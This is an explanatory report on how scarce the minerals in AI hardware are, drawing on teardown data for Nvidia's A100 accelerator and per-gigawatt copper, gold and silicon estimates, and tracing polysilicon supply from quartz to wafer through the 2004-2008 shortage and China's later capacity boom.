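# Scarce minerals in computing hardware and how fast their extraction can grow

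## What does it mean for a mineral to be scarce?

Manufacturers build AI chips, and the data centers that house them, largely from mined materials. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that tracks mineral supplies, groups the main minerals by component in its *Key Minerals in Data Centers Infographic* (2025). The chips need silicon, gallium and germanium. Circuit boards need copper, gold, silver and tin, and heat sinks need aluminum and copper. Data storage needs magnets that contain rare earths, a family of 17 metals.

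The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI hardware. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about two and a half years. Mines take far longer to open. The 203 operating mines examined in *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) took an average of 14 years to go from discovery to production. Whether mineral supply can keep up with computing depends partly on how much material each unit of computing needs. Newer chips perform more calculations each, so the number of chips grows more slowly than their combined power. In one recent quarter, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, grew about 65 percent by count while the computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The answer also depends on what "scarce" means, since a mineral can be plentiful in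 rock and still hard to buy.

### From ore to component

Copper production follows the usual steps. Miners dig ore, which is rock with enough of a wanted element to be worth processing. The ore grade is the share of that element in the rock. At a grade of 0.5 percent, a mine has to dig at least 200 tons of ore for each ton of copper. Copper grades have generally declined, according to S&P Global (2026). A mill crushes the ore and removes most of the waste, leaving a powder called concentrate.

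A smelter then melts the concentrate and casts the copper into thick slabs called anodes. At one smelter in Arizona, each anode weighs about 390 kilograms and is 99.8 percent copper, according to the USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*. That is still not pure enough for most electrical uses, so an electrolytic refinery passes a current through a solution to move copper from the anode to a second plate, the cathode, leaving most of the impurities behind. The cathode is more than 99.99 percent copper, and manufacturers turn it into wire, connectors and the fine circuitry of microprocessors.

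Refining here means all the steps that turn ore or concentrate into a metal or compound pure enough for its user. For some materials, the last steps are a separate industry. Makers of aluminum alloys can use ordinary silicon metal, but chipmakers need polysilicon, a highly purified form that also goes into solar cells.

Mining and refining often happen in different countries. Chile mined 5.3 million tons of copper in 2025 and refined 1.7 million. China mined 1.8 million tons and refined 14 million, almost half the world's refined copper. A new mine therefore adds little usable metal unless smelters and refineries have spare capacity to process its concentrate.

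### Reserves, resources and yearly output

Crustal abundance is an element's average share of the Earth's crust, usually given in parts per million. It is a poor guide to supply because miners look for places where geological processes have concentrated the element above that average.

USGS calls a concentration of a mineral a resource if extracting it is profitable now or might become so. Resources include deposits that geologists have located and deposits they only infer exist. Reserves are the part of the resources that companies could extract at a profit at the time of the estimate, whether or not anyone has built a mine there. For copper, USGS puts world reserves at 980 million tons. In its most recent assessment of copper resources, USGS estimated that identified deposits held 1.5 billion tons in 2015 and undiscovered deposits another 3.5 billion.

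The world mined about 23 million tons of copper in 2025. Current reserves equal 43 years of mining at that rate, but reserves can grow while mining continues, so copper won't necessarily run out in 43 years. In 1970, world copper reserves were about 280 million tons. Mines have since produced about 712 million tons, two and a half times that amount, and reserves are now 3.5 times as large as they were in 1970.

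Reserves grew because they are what USGS calls a "working inventory". Drilling costs money, so a mining company has little reason to prove the existence of ore it will not need for half a century. When stocks of proven ore run down, companies drill more. A higher price or a cheaper method can also turn known but unprofitable rock into reserves without any discovery, and a fall in price can do the reverse. This does not guarantee that reserves will always grow, but it means the ratio of reserves to output reflects how far ahead the industry has planned and is a poor guide to how much metal exists. The figures are also rough. USGS compiles them from companies, governments and journals rather than measuring reserves itself, and it carries some national figures forward for years for lack of new information.

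Reserves are a stock, an amount that exists at one moment, while mine output is a flow, an amount per year. The distinction also matters for computing. Computing capacity, the total calculations per second that installed AI chips can perform, is a stock, while the number of chips sold in a year is a flow. Manufacturers use minerals when they build chips, so yearly mineral demand follows sales. If capacity stopped growing, however large it was, the industry would need new material only to replace worn-out or outdated machines. Some minerals also have large stocks above ground. The US Treasury holds 8,130 tons of gold, about two and a half years of the world's mine output.

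The size of a mineral's stock does not determine how far its flow responds to demand. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent. Gold is a rough example. Its average price rose 38 percent in 2025 while world mine output rose less than one percent, which implies an elasticity of around 0.02 over that year. A mine built because of a high price takes a long time to start selling its output, so the response should be larger over a decade.

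Lead time is the number of years between a discovery, or a decision to build, and the first output of a mine or plant. It is much longer when counted from discovery, so a lead time is hard to interpret without its starting point.

Another reason supply can respond weakly to price is that some materials are by-products, which companies recover only because they are mining or processing something else. Bauxite, the main ore of aluminum, contains on average about 50 grams of gallium per ton, and most of the world's gallium comes from plants that process bauxite. A higher gallium price may lead a plant owner to install recovery equipment, but it gives hardly any reason to dig more bauxite, because aluminum pays for the mine.

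### Four kinds of scarcity

An element may be scarce because there is little of it in the ground. According to Nautilus' *Are Rare Earths Really That Rare*, gold makes up about 0.004 parts per million of the crust, which is four grams in a thousand tons of average rock.

Mining may also grow too slowly even where ore is known and rich enough. The owners of the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona planned to start production in 2030, 35 years after its discovery, and Manalo reports that the start could slip to the mid-2030s.

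Third, a mineral can be scarce because there is too little capacity to refine or purify it. In 2025, American mines extracted minerals containing heavy rare earths, which include the magnet metals terbium and dysprosium. According to USGS, several American companies produced small amounts of heavy-rare-earth compounds and metals from such material, but none in sustained commercial quantities.

Finally, a government may restrict supply. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which is newly extracted metal that still needs further purification. In December 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to January 27, 2027 (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). It has also suspended, until January 10, 2027, the rare-earth export controls it announced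 in October 2025 (AsiaOne, 2026, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). Indonesia bans exports of nickel ore and copper concentrate, and Congo (Kinshasa) sets quotas on cobalt.

These limits work at different speeds. A trade ban can begin or end with an announcement, and its effects show within months. US imports of germanium metal fell by an estimated 67 percent in 2025, which USGS attributes to a Chinese ban that took effect alongside the one on gallium. A shortage of mines or refineries lasts until somebody builds more. Finding more gallium would not help American buyers, because the world's known bauxite already contains more than a million tons of it and yearly output is only about 900 tons.

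### Silicon, gold and rare earths

People often name these three together as the scarce ingredients of computers, though they have little in common.

Silicon comes from silica, the main component of quartz and one of the most common substances in the crust. USGS describes the resources as abundant and, in most producing countries, adequate for many decades. Silicon metal was oversupplied in 2025, and its average US price over the first ten months was about 21 percent below the previous year's. If chipmakers ever run short of silicon, the cause is more likely to be a lack of purification plants or a trade dispute than a lack of silica, since China makes almost 80 percent of the world's silicon materials.

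Gold is rare in the crust, and its reserves equal only about 20 years of output, but chipmakers can easily buy it if they pay its high price. Jewelry and physical bars account for nearly two-thirds of yearly consumption and electrical and electronic products for only 7 percent, so electronics firms could get more by outbidding other buyers.

Rare earths are more common than their name suggests. Cerium, the most abundant, makes up about 60 parts per million of the crust, and thulium and lutetium, the least abundant, about 0.5, according to USGS's *Rare Earths Statistics and Information*. Even those two are more than a hundred times as abundant as gold. But rare earths are seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining, as USGS's *Rare Earth Elements* explains, so most of the world's supply comes from a few sources. China mined about 70 percent of the total in 2025.

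The ratio of reserves to annual output doesn't measure how easily supply can be cut off. Rare-earth reserves would last more than two centuries at present output and gold reserves 20 years, but rare earths are the ones a single government can largely withhold.

### What lists of critical minerals measure

Governments publish lists of "critical minerals", but a mineral doesn't have to be rare in the Earth's crust to be on the American one. Under a legal definition from 2020, a mineral qualifies if it is essential to the country's economic and national security, has a vulnerable supply chain and serves an essential function in manufacturing.

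The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Geological Survey's Critical Minerals List* (2026) describes how USGS applied it in 2025. The agency modeled 1,200 possible trade disruptions across 84 mineral commodities. It weighted the economic damage from each disruption by its probability and listed a mineral if the expected net loss to US gross domestic product exceeded $2 million a year. A disruption with a one percent chance of happening in any year and a cost of $300 million would be enough, since its expected cost is $3 million a year. The results depend largely on how much of a mineral the United States imports and on whether production is concentrated in a few places. USGS listed zirconium instead because its supply chain contained a single point of failure, and it judged cesium, rubidium and scandium qualitatively because it lacked data.

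The final list has 60 entries. Silicon is on it, and so are copper and 16 of the 17 rare earths. Gold is not.

The threshold is very low for an economy of about $30 trillion, so a mineral's place on the list means that USGS sees some risk, but not necessarily a large one. In addition to using the model, USGS added metallurgical coal and uranium on the advice of the Department of Energy, and phosphate on the advice of the Department of Agriculture.

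A mineral can also be added to a list of critical minerals without any change in the amount in the ground. USGS judged copper and silicon noncritical for its 2022 list, using data from 2015 to 2018, then added both in 2025 after it changed its method and switched to 2023 data. The Department of Energy, which keeps a separate list of materials that matter for energy, had already included both in 2023.

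## How much of each mineral is in AI hardware?

Companies publish little about what their AI hardware contains, so most public figures come from researchers who took the hardware apart. The most detailed figures are for the A100, an AI accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models) that Nvidia released in 2020. Until late 2023, it was the most common accelerator in the computer clusters that trained AI models.

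### One accelerator

Nvidia's A100 module weighs about 1.5 kilograms, most of which is the heat sink. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Kluge Corrêa et al., 2025) gives the mass of 32 elements in one module. Cloud companies supplied broken units, and a laboratory sorted the parts into four groups: the heat sink, the circuit board, the main chip with its memory, and the power regulators. The laboratory crushed each group, heated it to 500°C for two hours to remove the plastics, and ground the rest to powder. It then dissolved small samples in hot acid and fed the solution into a plasma, where each element gives off light at its own wavelengths. The brightness of that light shows how much of the element the sample contains.

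Copper made up 1,374 grams, or about 91 percent of the total. The next largest amounts were iron (46 grams), tin (20), silicon (13), nickel (11) and aluminum (7). The precious metals together weighed less than a gram, with 0.55 grams of silver, 0.20 of palladium, 0.06 of platinum and 0.04 of gold.

About 1,300 grams of the copper is in the heat sink. Copper conducts heat well, and the module turns up to 400 watts of electricity into heat. Another 69 grams is in the circuit board, mainly as wiring. The power regulators, which lower the voltage and supply the chip with up to 1,000 amperes, contain only six grams.

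The chip and its memory contain 3.7 of the 13 grams of silicon. Most of the rest is in the circuit board, presumably in the glass fiber that stiffens it. The chip's silicon is in dies, the thin rectangles that carry the circuits. One large die does the calculations and six smaller ones hold the memory. Together they cover 1,353 square millimeters, a little more than two postage stamps.

The gold figure is less reliable than the copper figure. Manufacturers use gold mainly on connector pins and contacts, but the laboratory found 70 percent of the gold in the heat sink. The heat sink is so heavy that about 20 parts per million of gold in the powdered sample is enough to produce that result. That gold could have been in the metal or come from contamination.

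The list of 32 elements doesn't include rare earths, gallium, germanium, tantalum or tungsten. The laboratory used one of its acid mixtures specifically to find silicon, tantalum and gallium, so the module probably holds no more than traces of tantalum and gallium. Other parts of a data center could contain larger amounts. The analysis left between 1.7 and 7.6 percent of each group's mass unmeasured.

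Falk and colleagues used these masses to estimate the materials in the hardware that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They calculate that if an A100 lasts one year, the training wore out the equivalent of 5,029 A100s, containing seven tons of "toxic" elements. Copper, which they count as toxic, accounts for 6.9 of the seven tons, an amount the world's mines produce in about ten seconds.

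### Metal depletion

Mass is a crude measure because it treats a gram of gold and a gram of iron alike. Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from the mine to disposal, has an indicator that weights metals by their rarity. The analyst multiplies the mass of each metal by a factor and adds up the results. For a metal *i*, the factor is

(E*i* / R*i*²) ÷ (E*Sb* / R*Sb*²)

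where E is the amount the world extracts each year, R is the estimated amount in the Earth's crust, and Sb is antimony, the reference metal. The result is in grams of antimony equivalent. Because R enters as a square, a gram of gold counts tens of thousands of times as much as a gram of copper. An error of a few hundredths of a gram of gold can therefore change the score of a whole accelerator.

*More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) applied the indicator to the A100, using the same laboratory data. The heat sink accounted for 80 percent of the metal depletion from manufacturing and the circuit board for 14 percent. The paper attributes the heat sink's share to its copper and much of the board's share to gold on pins and connectors.

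The French environment agency, ADEME, published a wider study the next year, *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l’intelligence artificielle*, for which Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2026) took apart eight graphics cards. They put the manufacture of one A100 at 6.05 grams of antimony equivalent, and that of the L4, a small card weighing 169 grams, at 2.5 grams. Where they had no laboratory analysis, they relied on visible parts, public specifications and generic data about electronics.

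Generic data can be far off for metals. ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the detailed analysis of the A100 changed its estimated carbon footprint by less than 2 percent but raised some other results, mainly for minerals and metals, by up to 33 percent.

It is also hard to tell whether metal use per card is rising. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) modeled 174 Nvidia cards and found that metal depletion per card had stayed nearly constant since 2013. But their model gives every card the A100's score for all parts except the main die and the memory. Since the die and memory contribute almost nothing to metal depletion, the flat trend follows from this assumption. Their estimate for the L4 is more than twice ADEME's.

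The depletion score reflects only how much of a metal is in the ground and how fast the world extracts it, so an export ban on gallium would not change its factor.

### One server

A server is a complete computer built to sit in a rack with others. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society, list the materials in a standard one weighing 15.8 kilograms:

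- 12.3 kilograms of iron and its alloys
- 1,420 grams of aluminum, in the chassis and heat sinks
- 1,000 grams of copper, in wiring, circuit boards and heat sinks
- 60 grams of tin, in the solder that joins parts to the boards
- 10 grams of tungsten, in the vertical connections inside chips
- 1.2 grams of gold, on connectors and circuit boards
- 0.3 grams of tantalum, in capacitors, which store small amounts of charge
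- 0.7 to 5 grams of rare earths, in the magnets of hard disks

The tungsten figure looks too high for that use, because the connections are microscopic and all the silicon in the A100's chip and memory weighs less than four grams. The range for rare earths depends on how many hard disks the server has.

Schön and colleagues could not give a precise list for an AI server because manufacturers keep the designs secret. But AI servers often hold eight accelerators, which allows a rough estimate. Eight A100 accelerators contain 11 kilograms of copper, eleven times as much as the whole standard server, and about 0.34 grams of gold, less than a third of the standard server's amount. If both measurements are right, adding accelerators to a server multiplies its copper but raises its gold only modestly.

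Newer AI servers also differ from those built around the A100. Air often can't carry away enough heat from tightly packed accelerators, so operators pump liquid through copper or aluminum plates that sit on the chips. Higher currents require thicker copper bars and connectors. Inside the accelerator package, many fine copper links connect the main die to the memory. Fan and pump motors often contain rare-earth magnets, so a data center without hard disks would still use rare earths.

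### One gigawatt

Developers describe large data centers by their electric power. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would power 2.5 million A100s at 400 watts each. Those GPUs would contain about 3,400 tons of copper, 51 tons of tin, 34 tons of silicon, 1.4 tons of silver and 0.1 tons of gold. Only nine tons of the silicon would be in the chips and memory.

With eight accelerators per server, the site would have 312,500 servers. If the rest of each server resembled the standard one, the totals would rise to about 3,700 tons of copper, 460 tons of aluminum, 70 tons of tin and half a ton of gold. Hard-disk magnets would add 0.2 to 1.6 tons of rare earths.

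These figures are rough, with errors in both directions. A real one-gigawatt site would have fewer accelerators, because processors, network equipment and cooling also need power. Newer accelerators also each draw more power but are not necessarily heavier. Nvidia's GH200, which combines an accelerator with a general-purpose processor, weighs 1.42 kilograms, slightly less than the A100. But the estimate leaves out network switches and everything in the building that delivers power or removes heat.

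Most of the copper in a data center is in transformers, switchgear, power cables, grounding and cooling equipment rather than in the accelerators and servers. A common rule of thumb in the copper industry is 27 tons per megawatt for a whole data center, or 27,000 tons per gigawatt, about seven times the amount in the accelerators and servers. The rule is older than today's densely packed AI racks and may not fit them well, but an estimate based only on chips would clearly be much too low.

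The network uses copper for short cables and optical fiber for longer distances. Manufacturers add germanium to the glass of the fiber and make the lasers for optical links from gallium compounds. Some power-supply chips also contain gallium. None of the teardowns covers these parts, so the amounts of germanium and gallium per gigawatt are much less certain than the amount of copper.

### Shares of world demand

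*Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that by 2030 data centers could account for about 2 percent of world demand for copper and for silicon, more than 3 percent for rare earths and about 11 percent for gallium. These figures cover all data centers, including those that do no AI work.

The copper estimate fits the industry's rule of thumb of 27,000 tons per gigawatt of data center capacity. Two percent of the 23 million tons mined in 2025 is 460,000 tons, enough for 17 gigawatts of new data centers a year.

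The silicon estimate is much harder to reconcile with the A100 analysis. Two percent of the world's silicon would be on the order of 100,000 tons a year, or several thousand tons for each of those 17 gigawatts, while the accelerators for one gigawatt contain 34 tons. Chipmakers discard a lot of silicon while making a die, but probably not enough to explain a more than hundredfold gap. The IEA's figure is plausible only if it includes a lot of silicon outside the accelerators. The gap for rare earths is similar. World output is roughly 400,000 tons a year, so 3 percent would be about 700 tons per gigawatt, hundreds of times the amount in the disk magnets.

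At current world output, the estimated gallium share equals about 100 tons a year. It is the largest of the four shares and the least supported by hardware measurements.

Morand and colleagues made a newer estimate for accelerators alone by combining their model with Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's sales from October 2023 to September 2024. They put the total metal depletion of that year's accelerators at 18.7 tons of antimony equivalent, with a range of 15.6 to 22.5. They calculate that this equals what a sustainable yearly budget for metal extraction would allot to 591,000 people, less than 0.01% of the world's population.

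The 18.7 tons corresponds to 3.1 million accelerators at about six grams each. If these had the A100's composition, they contained about 4,300 tons of copper and 130 kilograms of gold, or 0.02 percent of a year's copper mining and 0.004 percent of a year's gold mining. Nvidia has sold more since then, including over a million accelerators in each quarter of 2025.

GreenIT.fr (2025), a French group that studies the environmental effects of computing, expects the number of accelerators in use, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, to rise from 9 million in 2025 to 61 million in 2030. If each contained as much copper as an A100, the added units would take about 14,000 tons of copper a year, or 0.06 percent of current mine output. Replacing worn-out units would take more.

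### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The A100 studies count only the module, while *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which examines the development of a speech model called Moshi, also counts other hardware. It finds that making power supplies is one of the largest contributors to resource depletion, along with making GPUs and memory.

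*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) describes an assessment by Adrien Berthelot and colleagues of a generative AI service that people use through a website. One year of the service required as much metal and mineral material as the production of 5,659 smartphones. Almost all of it was for users' own devices and web servers, which a study limited to accelerators would have left out.

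Manufacturing losses are another source of disagreement. *From FLOPs to Footprints* counts only the metal in the finished module. Lees-Perasso and colleagues add an assumed loss of 0, 5 or 30 percent for each metal, with lower rates for more expensive metals on the reasoning that factories waste less of them. For the dies, they also estimate the waste from incomplete dies at the edge of the round silicon wafer, from cutting, and from dies with defects. They took the defect rate from a general model because they had no data from the manufacturer.

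Better disclosure would remove much of this uncertainty. Nvidia has published a carbon footprint for a board with eight H100s, but Morand and colleagues found no information in it on metal depletion. They also had to leave out the newer B200 and B300 because they could not find their die sizes. Academic studies are only partly open too, because the providers of the commercial databases they use forbid them to publish some of the underlying figures.

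The table gives the material needed to build one gigawatt and compares it with one year of world output, taken from rounded USGS figures. The amounts for servers and accelerators are calculated for standard servers and A100s. The last column gives the IEA's 2025 estimates for all data centers in 2030.

| Material | Tons per gigawatt | Share of yearly world output | Source of the amount | All data centers in 2030, share of world demand |
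|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, whole data center | 27,000 | 0.1% | Industry rule of thumb | 2% |
| Copper, servers and accelerators | 3,700 | 0.02% | Falk and colleagues, 2025; Schön and colleagues, 2025 | – |
| Aluminum, servers and accelerators | 460 | Under 0.001% | Falk and colleagues, 2025; Schön and colleagues, 2025 | – |
| Tin, servers and accelerators | 70 | 0.02% | Falk and colleagues, 2025; Schön and colleagues, 2025 | – |
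| Silicon, accelerators only | 34 | Under 0.001% | Falk and colleagues, 2025 | 2% |
| Silver, accelerators only | 1.4 | 0.005% | Falk and colleagues, 2025 | – |
| Gold, servers and accelerators | 0.5 | 0.01% | Falk and colleagues, 2025; Schön and colleagues, 2025 | – |
| Rare earths, disk magnets only | 0.2–1.6 | Under 0.001% | Schön and colleagues, 2025 | Over 3% |
| Gallium | No measurement | – | – | 11% |

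## Could silicon run short?

Silicon is the second most abundant element in the Earth's crust, so the raw material will not run out. There could still be a shortage if factories can't turn enough quartz into wafers, the thin disks on which manufacturers build chips, or if some of those factories can't get enough of the special quartz they need.

### From quartz to wafer

Silicon production starts with quartz or quartzite, which are almost pure silica. A smelter mixes lumps of the rock with coal, coke or wood chips and heats the mixture to about 2,000°C in an electric furnace. The carbon strips the oxygen from the silica (SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO), and liquid silicon collects at the bottom. This silicon metal is 98 to 99 percent pure, but even traces of boron or phosphorus change how a chip conducts electricity.

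A polysilicon plant removes traces of other elements by turning the metal into a gas and back. In the Siemens process, the most common method, the plant reacts ground silicon with hydrogen chloride to make a liquid that boils at about 32°C. Distilling the liquid removes compounds of other elements. The plant then vaporizes the liquid and passes it over hot silicon rods, where it breaks down and leaves a layer of pure silicon. According to Thunder Said Energy's *Global polysilicon production capacity*, this step takes 80 to 110 hours at 600 to 1,100°C. Chipmakers commonly ask for a purity of 99.999999999 percent, or one foreign atom in a hundred billion. Solar cells work with less pure material.

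Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, but a chip needs one continuous crystal. Manufacturers melt the polysilicon in a crucible, a large bowl of fused quartz. They touch a small seed crystal to the surface of the melt and slowly pull it upward as it turns. Silicon freezes onto the seed in the same atomic pattern and forms a cylinder that can weigh several hundred kilograms. Wire saws cut the cylinder into slices, which machines grind and polish into wafers.

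The table gives rough figures for each step. The silicon metal figures are for 2025 and come from Schnebele's *Silicon*, a chapter of the USGS's yearly mineral summaries. They exclude the United States, whose output is confidential. The quartz figure is the theoretical minimum, since silica is only 47 percent silicon by weight. China's share of polysilicon is for 2024 and comes from *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* (2025) by Bernreuter Research, a German firm that specializes in this market. The crystal figure assumes that sawing and polishing remove a quarter of the material.

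| Material | Purity | Yearly output | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz for silicon metal | About 99% silica | At least 10 million tons | Many, with most of the demand in China |
| Silicon metal | 98–99% | 4.6 million tons | China 87%, Brazil 4%, Norway 3% |
| Polysilicon | Over 99.999%, and far higher for chips | Over 1.4 million tons | China 93.5% |
| Single crystals for chips | Up to 99.999999999% | About 22,000 tons | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany |
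| Chip wafers | Up to 99.999999999% | About 16,400 tons | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany |

China's lead in polysilicon is mostly in solar-grade material. China made about 98 percent of the world's solar wafers in 2023, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis*, but the largest makers of chip wafers are two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. Much of the chip-grade polysilicon comes from older Western producers such as Wacker in Germany and Hemlock in Michigan.

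### The weight of the world's chip wafers

The largest standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and 775 micrometers thick. Its volume is π × (15 cm)² × 0.0775 cm, or 54.8 cubic centimeters. Silicon weighs 2.33 grams per cubic centimeter, so the wafer weighs about 128 grams.

Silicon wafer shipments totaled 14,041 million square inches from the fourth quarter of 2025 through the third quarter of 2026. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's association of suppliers, put the first three quarters at 3,437, 3,275 and 3,573 million. Shipments in the last quarter were 3,756 million, 13.4 percent more than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). If all of this were 300 mm wafers, which have an area of 109.6 square inches each, it would amount to 128 million wafers weighing about 16,400 tons. The actual weight is slightly lower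 because some wafers are smaller, and smaller wafers are thinner.

The world's chip wafers therefore contain about 0.36 percent as much silicon as a year's output of silicon metal, and 1.2 percent as much as a year's output of polysilicon. AI accelerators use only some of those wafers.

Manufacturers use much more silicon than ends up in wafers. Crystal growers cut off the tapered ends of each crystal and leave some silicon behind in the crucible, and sawing turns much of the rest into dust. Companies rarely publish these losses, but we can estimate them. The world produced 363,000 tons of polysilicon in 2015, and the solar industry used about 90 percent of the supply around that time, according to PV Tech's *Perpetual polysilicon overcapacity to hit producers*. That left roughly 36,000 tons for chips, more than twice the weight of the wafers in the calculation above, even though chipmakers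 bought fewer wafers in 2015 than they do now. So probably less than half of the polysilicon made for chips reaches a wafer. This estimate is sensitive to the solar share. If solar used 93 percent, only 25,000 tons would have been left for chips.

More silicon is lost in the chip factory. The main die of an A100 measures 826 square millimeters. About 62 whole dies of that size fit on a round 300 mm wafer, covering 72 percent of it. If half of them had fatal defects, the working dies would make up 36 percent of the wafer. If 45 percent of the polysilicon had reached the wafer, about 16 percent of the polysilicon would end up in working dies, so each kilogram of working dies would take about six kilograms of polysilicon. The factory also grinds silicon off the back of many wafers before cutting them. Smaller dies waste less silicon because they fit closer to the wafer's edge and each is less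 likely to contain a defect.

### The shortage of 2004 to 2008

Until 1998, the solar industry was so small that it could run on scrap silicon from chip factories. Polysilicon plants served chipmakers, and contract prices swung from trough to peak or back every seven to eight years. Bernreuter Research attributes these swings to the long lead time for new plants, which can easily take three years to design, build and start up. Companies order plants when prices are high, and by the time the plants open, the shortage is often over.

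Polysilicon makers had invested heavily shortly before the chip market slumped in 1998, so they were wary of expanding again. Then Germany raised its guaranteed price for solar electricity in January 2004. Solar installations worldwide grew 90 percent that year, and demand for chip wafers grew 23 percent. By December, the price of solar-grade polysilicon for immediate delivery had almost doubled to about $55 per kilogram, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025). Producers refused to build new capacity without long-term contracts and large advance payments. Solar companies did not accept these terms until 2005, when the price had passed $80. Expanding an existing plant then took another 18 to 24 months.

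Meanwhile, the solar industry learned to use less silicon. Wafer makers cut thinner slices, which reduced the silicon in a watt of solar cells from 13 grams to 10 in one year. Companies ran down their stocks and bought more scrap from chip factories, nearly 4,000 tons in 2007. Others built solar panels that need no crystalline silicon. SunPower's cells needed less than eight grams per watt. Its chief executive, Tom Werner, told the trade magazine Sun & Wind Energy (2006) that he was not worried and that "capitalism will work," but the price of silicon kept rising for two more years.

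The price of polysilicon peaked in March 2008 at about $475 per kilogram, 17 times the 2003 average. New plants were already opening. In September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, which made solar projects harder to finance, and Spain ended a generous subsidy. By December, the price was $165, and by the second half of 2009 it was below $60.

The table shows the average spot price for each year, the growth of solar installations during the shortage years, and the available figures for world polysilicon output.

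| Year | Average spot price, dollars per kilogram | Growth in solar installations | Polysilicon output, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 28 | – | – |
| 2004 | 45 | 90% | – |
| 2005 | 115 | 35% | – |
| 2006 | 250 | 19% | – |
| 2007 | 330 | 62% | – |
| 2008 | 360 | 116% | – |
| 2009 | 80 | 25% | – |
| 2010 | 60 | 158% | – |
| 2011 | 56 | – | – |
| 2012 | 22 | – | – |
| 2013 | 17 | – | – |
| 2014 | 20.5 | – | 313,000 |
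| 2015 | 16 | – | 363,000 |
| 2016 | 15 | – | – |
| 2017 | 16 | Over 30% | – |
| 2018 | 13 | – | – |
| 2019 | 9 | – | – |

The shortage did little harm to chipmakers. In 2006, when solar growth fell to its lowest rate of the period, they took most of the additional polysilicon and production of chip wafers rose 21 percent. They could afford to outbid solar companies. In 2003, before the price rose, polysilicon already made up about an eighth of the wholesale price of a solar panel. For a modern accelerator, the share would be tiny even at the record price of $475 per kilogram. If 45 percent of the polysilicon reaches the wafer, a 300 mm wafer takes 0.28 kilograms, which would cost about $135 at that price. With 31 working A100 dies on the wafer, the polysilicon would cost a little over $4 per die, and the finished product sells for thousands of dollars.

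### How fast polysilicon grew

The number of polysilicon plants rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010. Output must have risen quickly, because yearly solar installations grew 18-fold over the same period. Even if each watt of solar capacity needed only half as much silicon by 2010, solar demand for polysilicon would have grown about ninefold, or 44 percent a year. Total output grew more slowly, because chipmakers still used much of the polysilicon in 2004 and their demand rose far less.

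A second expansion, mostly in China, was just as fast. Longgen Zhang, then chief executive of the producer Daqo, put Chinese capacity at 300,000 tons in 2017. By the end of 2024, it was about 3.25 million tons. Capacity grew almost 11-fold in those seven years, or about 40 percent a year, doubling every two years.

Both expansions were possible largely because neither required a new mine. Polysilicon plants buy silicon metal, which smelters make from common rock and which other industries already used in large quantities. A polysilicon plant is a chemical factory that a company can build wherever electricity is cheap. Three years is a long time in the chip business, but it is much shorter than the 14 years Manalo found for an average mine.

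High prices and advance payments financed the first wave of plants. The Chinese government also supported expansion by putting duties on polysilicon from the United States and South Korea in 2013, closing a large loophole in those duties in 2015 and subsidizing new plants. Many of the new plants were in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where coal-fired electricity is cheap. Companies kept building even when the market was oversupplied, because a new plant with low costs could drive older competitors out. Zhang predicted in 2018 that 200,000 tons of Chinese capacity "will be wiped out" and replaced.

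This rapid growth hurt producers, and more than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013, most of them in China. More closures in 2018 and 2019 left too little capacity when demand recovered, and the price rose from $6.75 in June 2020 to $39 in August 2022. The higher price set off the building boom that led to the recent glut. Unsold stocks reached 400,000 tons by the end of 2024, and by mid-2025 the Chinese price was below $4.50, less than most producers' running costs. Chinese producers cut output by 44 percent in the first half of 2025 but still had 367,000 tons in stock in June, according to TaiyangNews' *China Slashes Polysilicon Output; Inventory At 367,000 Tons*.

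World polysilicon output in 2025 was still above 1.4 million tons, almost four times the 2015 level, but less than half of what the plants could make. The surplus has continued in 2026. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon News* reports that a new 100,000-ton plant in Oman started up in February and later halted production for six months because it could not sell enough. Profit margins improved in the third quarter. Bernreuter Research warned in 2025 that another shortage could follow by 2028 if too many plants close.

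### What this means for chips

Making ten times as many chip wafers as the world does now, with the same losses, would take about 360,000 tons of polysilicon a year, roughly a quarter of the 2025 output. The idle plants alone could make several times that amount, but not at the purity that chips require. During the slump around 2000, polysilicon makers used their spare chip-grade capacity to make solar-grade material with a simplified process. Converting a solar-grade plant to chip-grade production is harder, because the plant needs better purification equipment and has to satisfy chipmakers that every batch is clean. One American plant stopped making polysilicon after failing to meet its customer's quality and volume requirements, according to Schnebele.

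The relevant capacity is therefore much smaller than the world total. Hemlock, which led the whole polysilicon market from 1994 to 2011, ranked only 14th in 2025, with a capacity of about 35,000 tons (pv magazine, *China dominates global polysilicon capacity, says Bernreuter Research*, 2025). That is still about as much as the entire chip industry was estimated to need in 2015. With so few large plants, an accident at one could matter a great deal. A hydrogen explosion shut Wacker's 20,000-ton plant in Tennessee for several months in 2017. In 2020, an explosion and a flood at two Chinese plants temporarily shut down 68,000 tons of capacity, and the spot price rose from $6.75 to $12.45 in less than three months.

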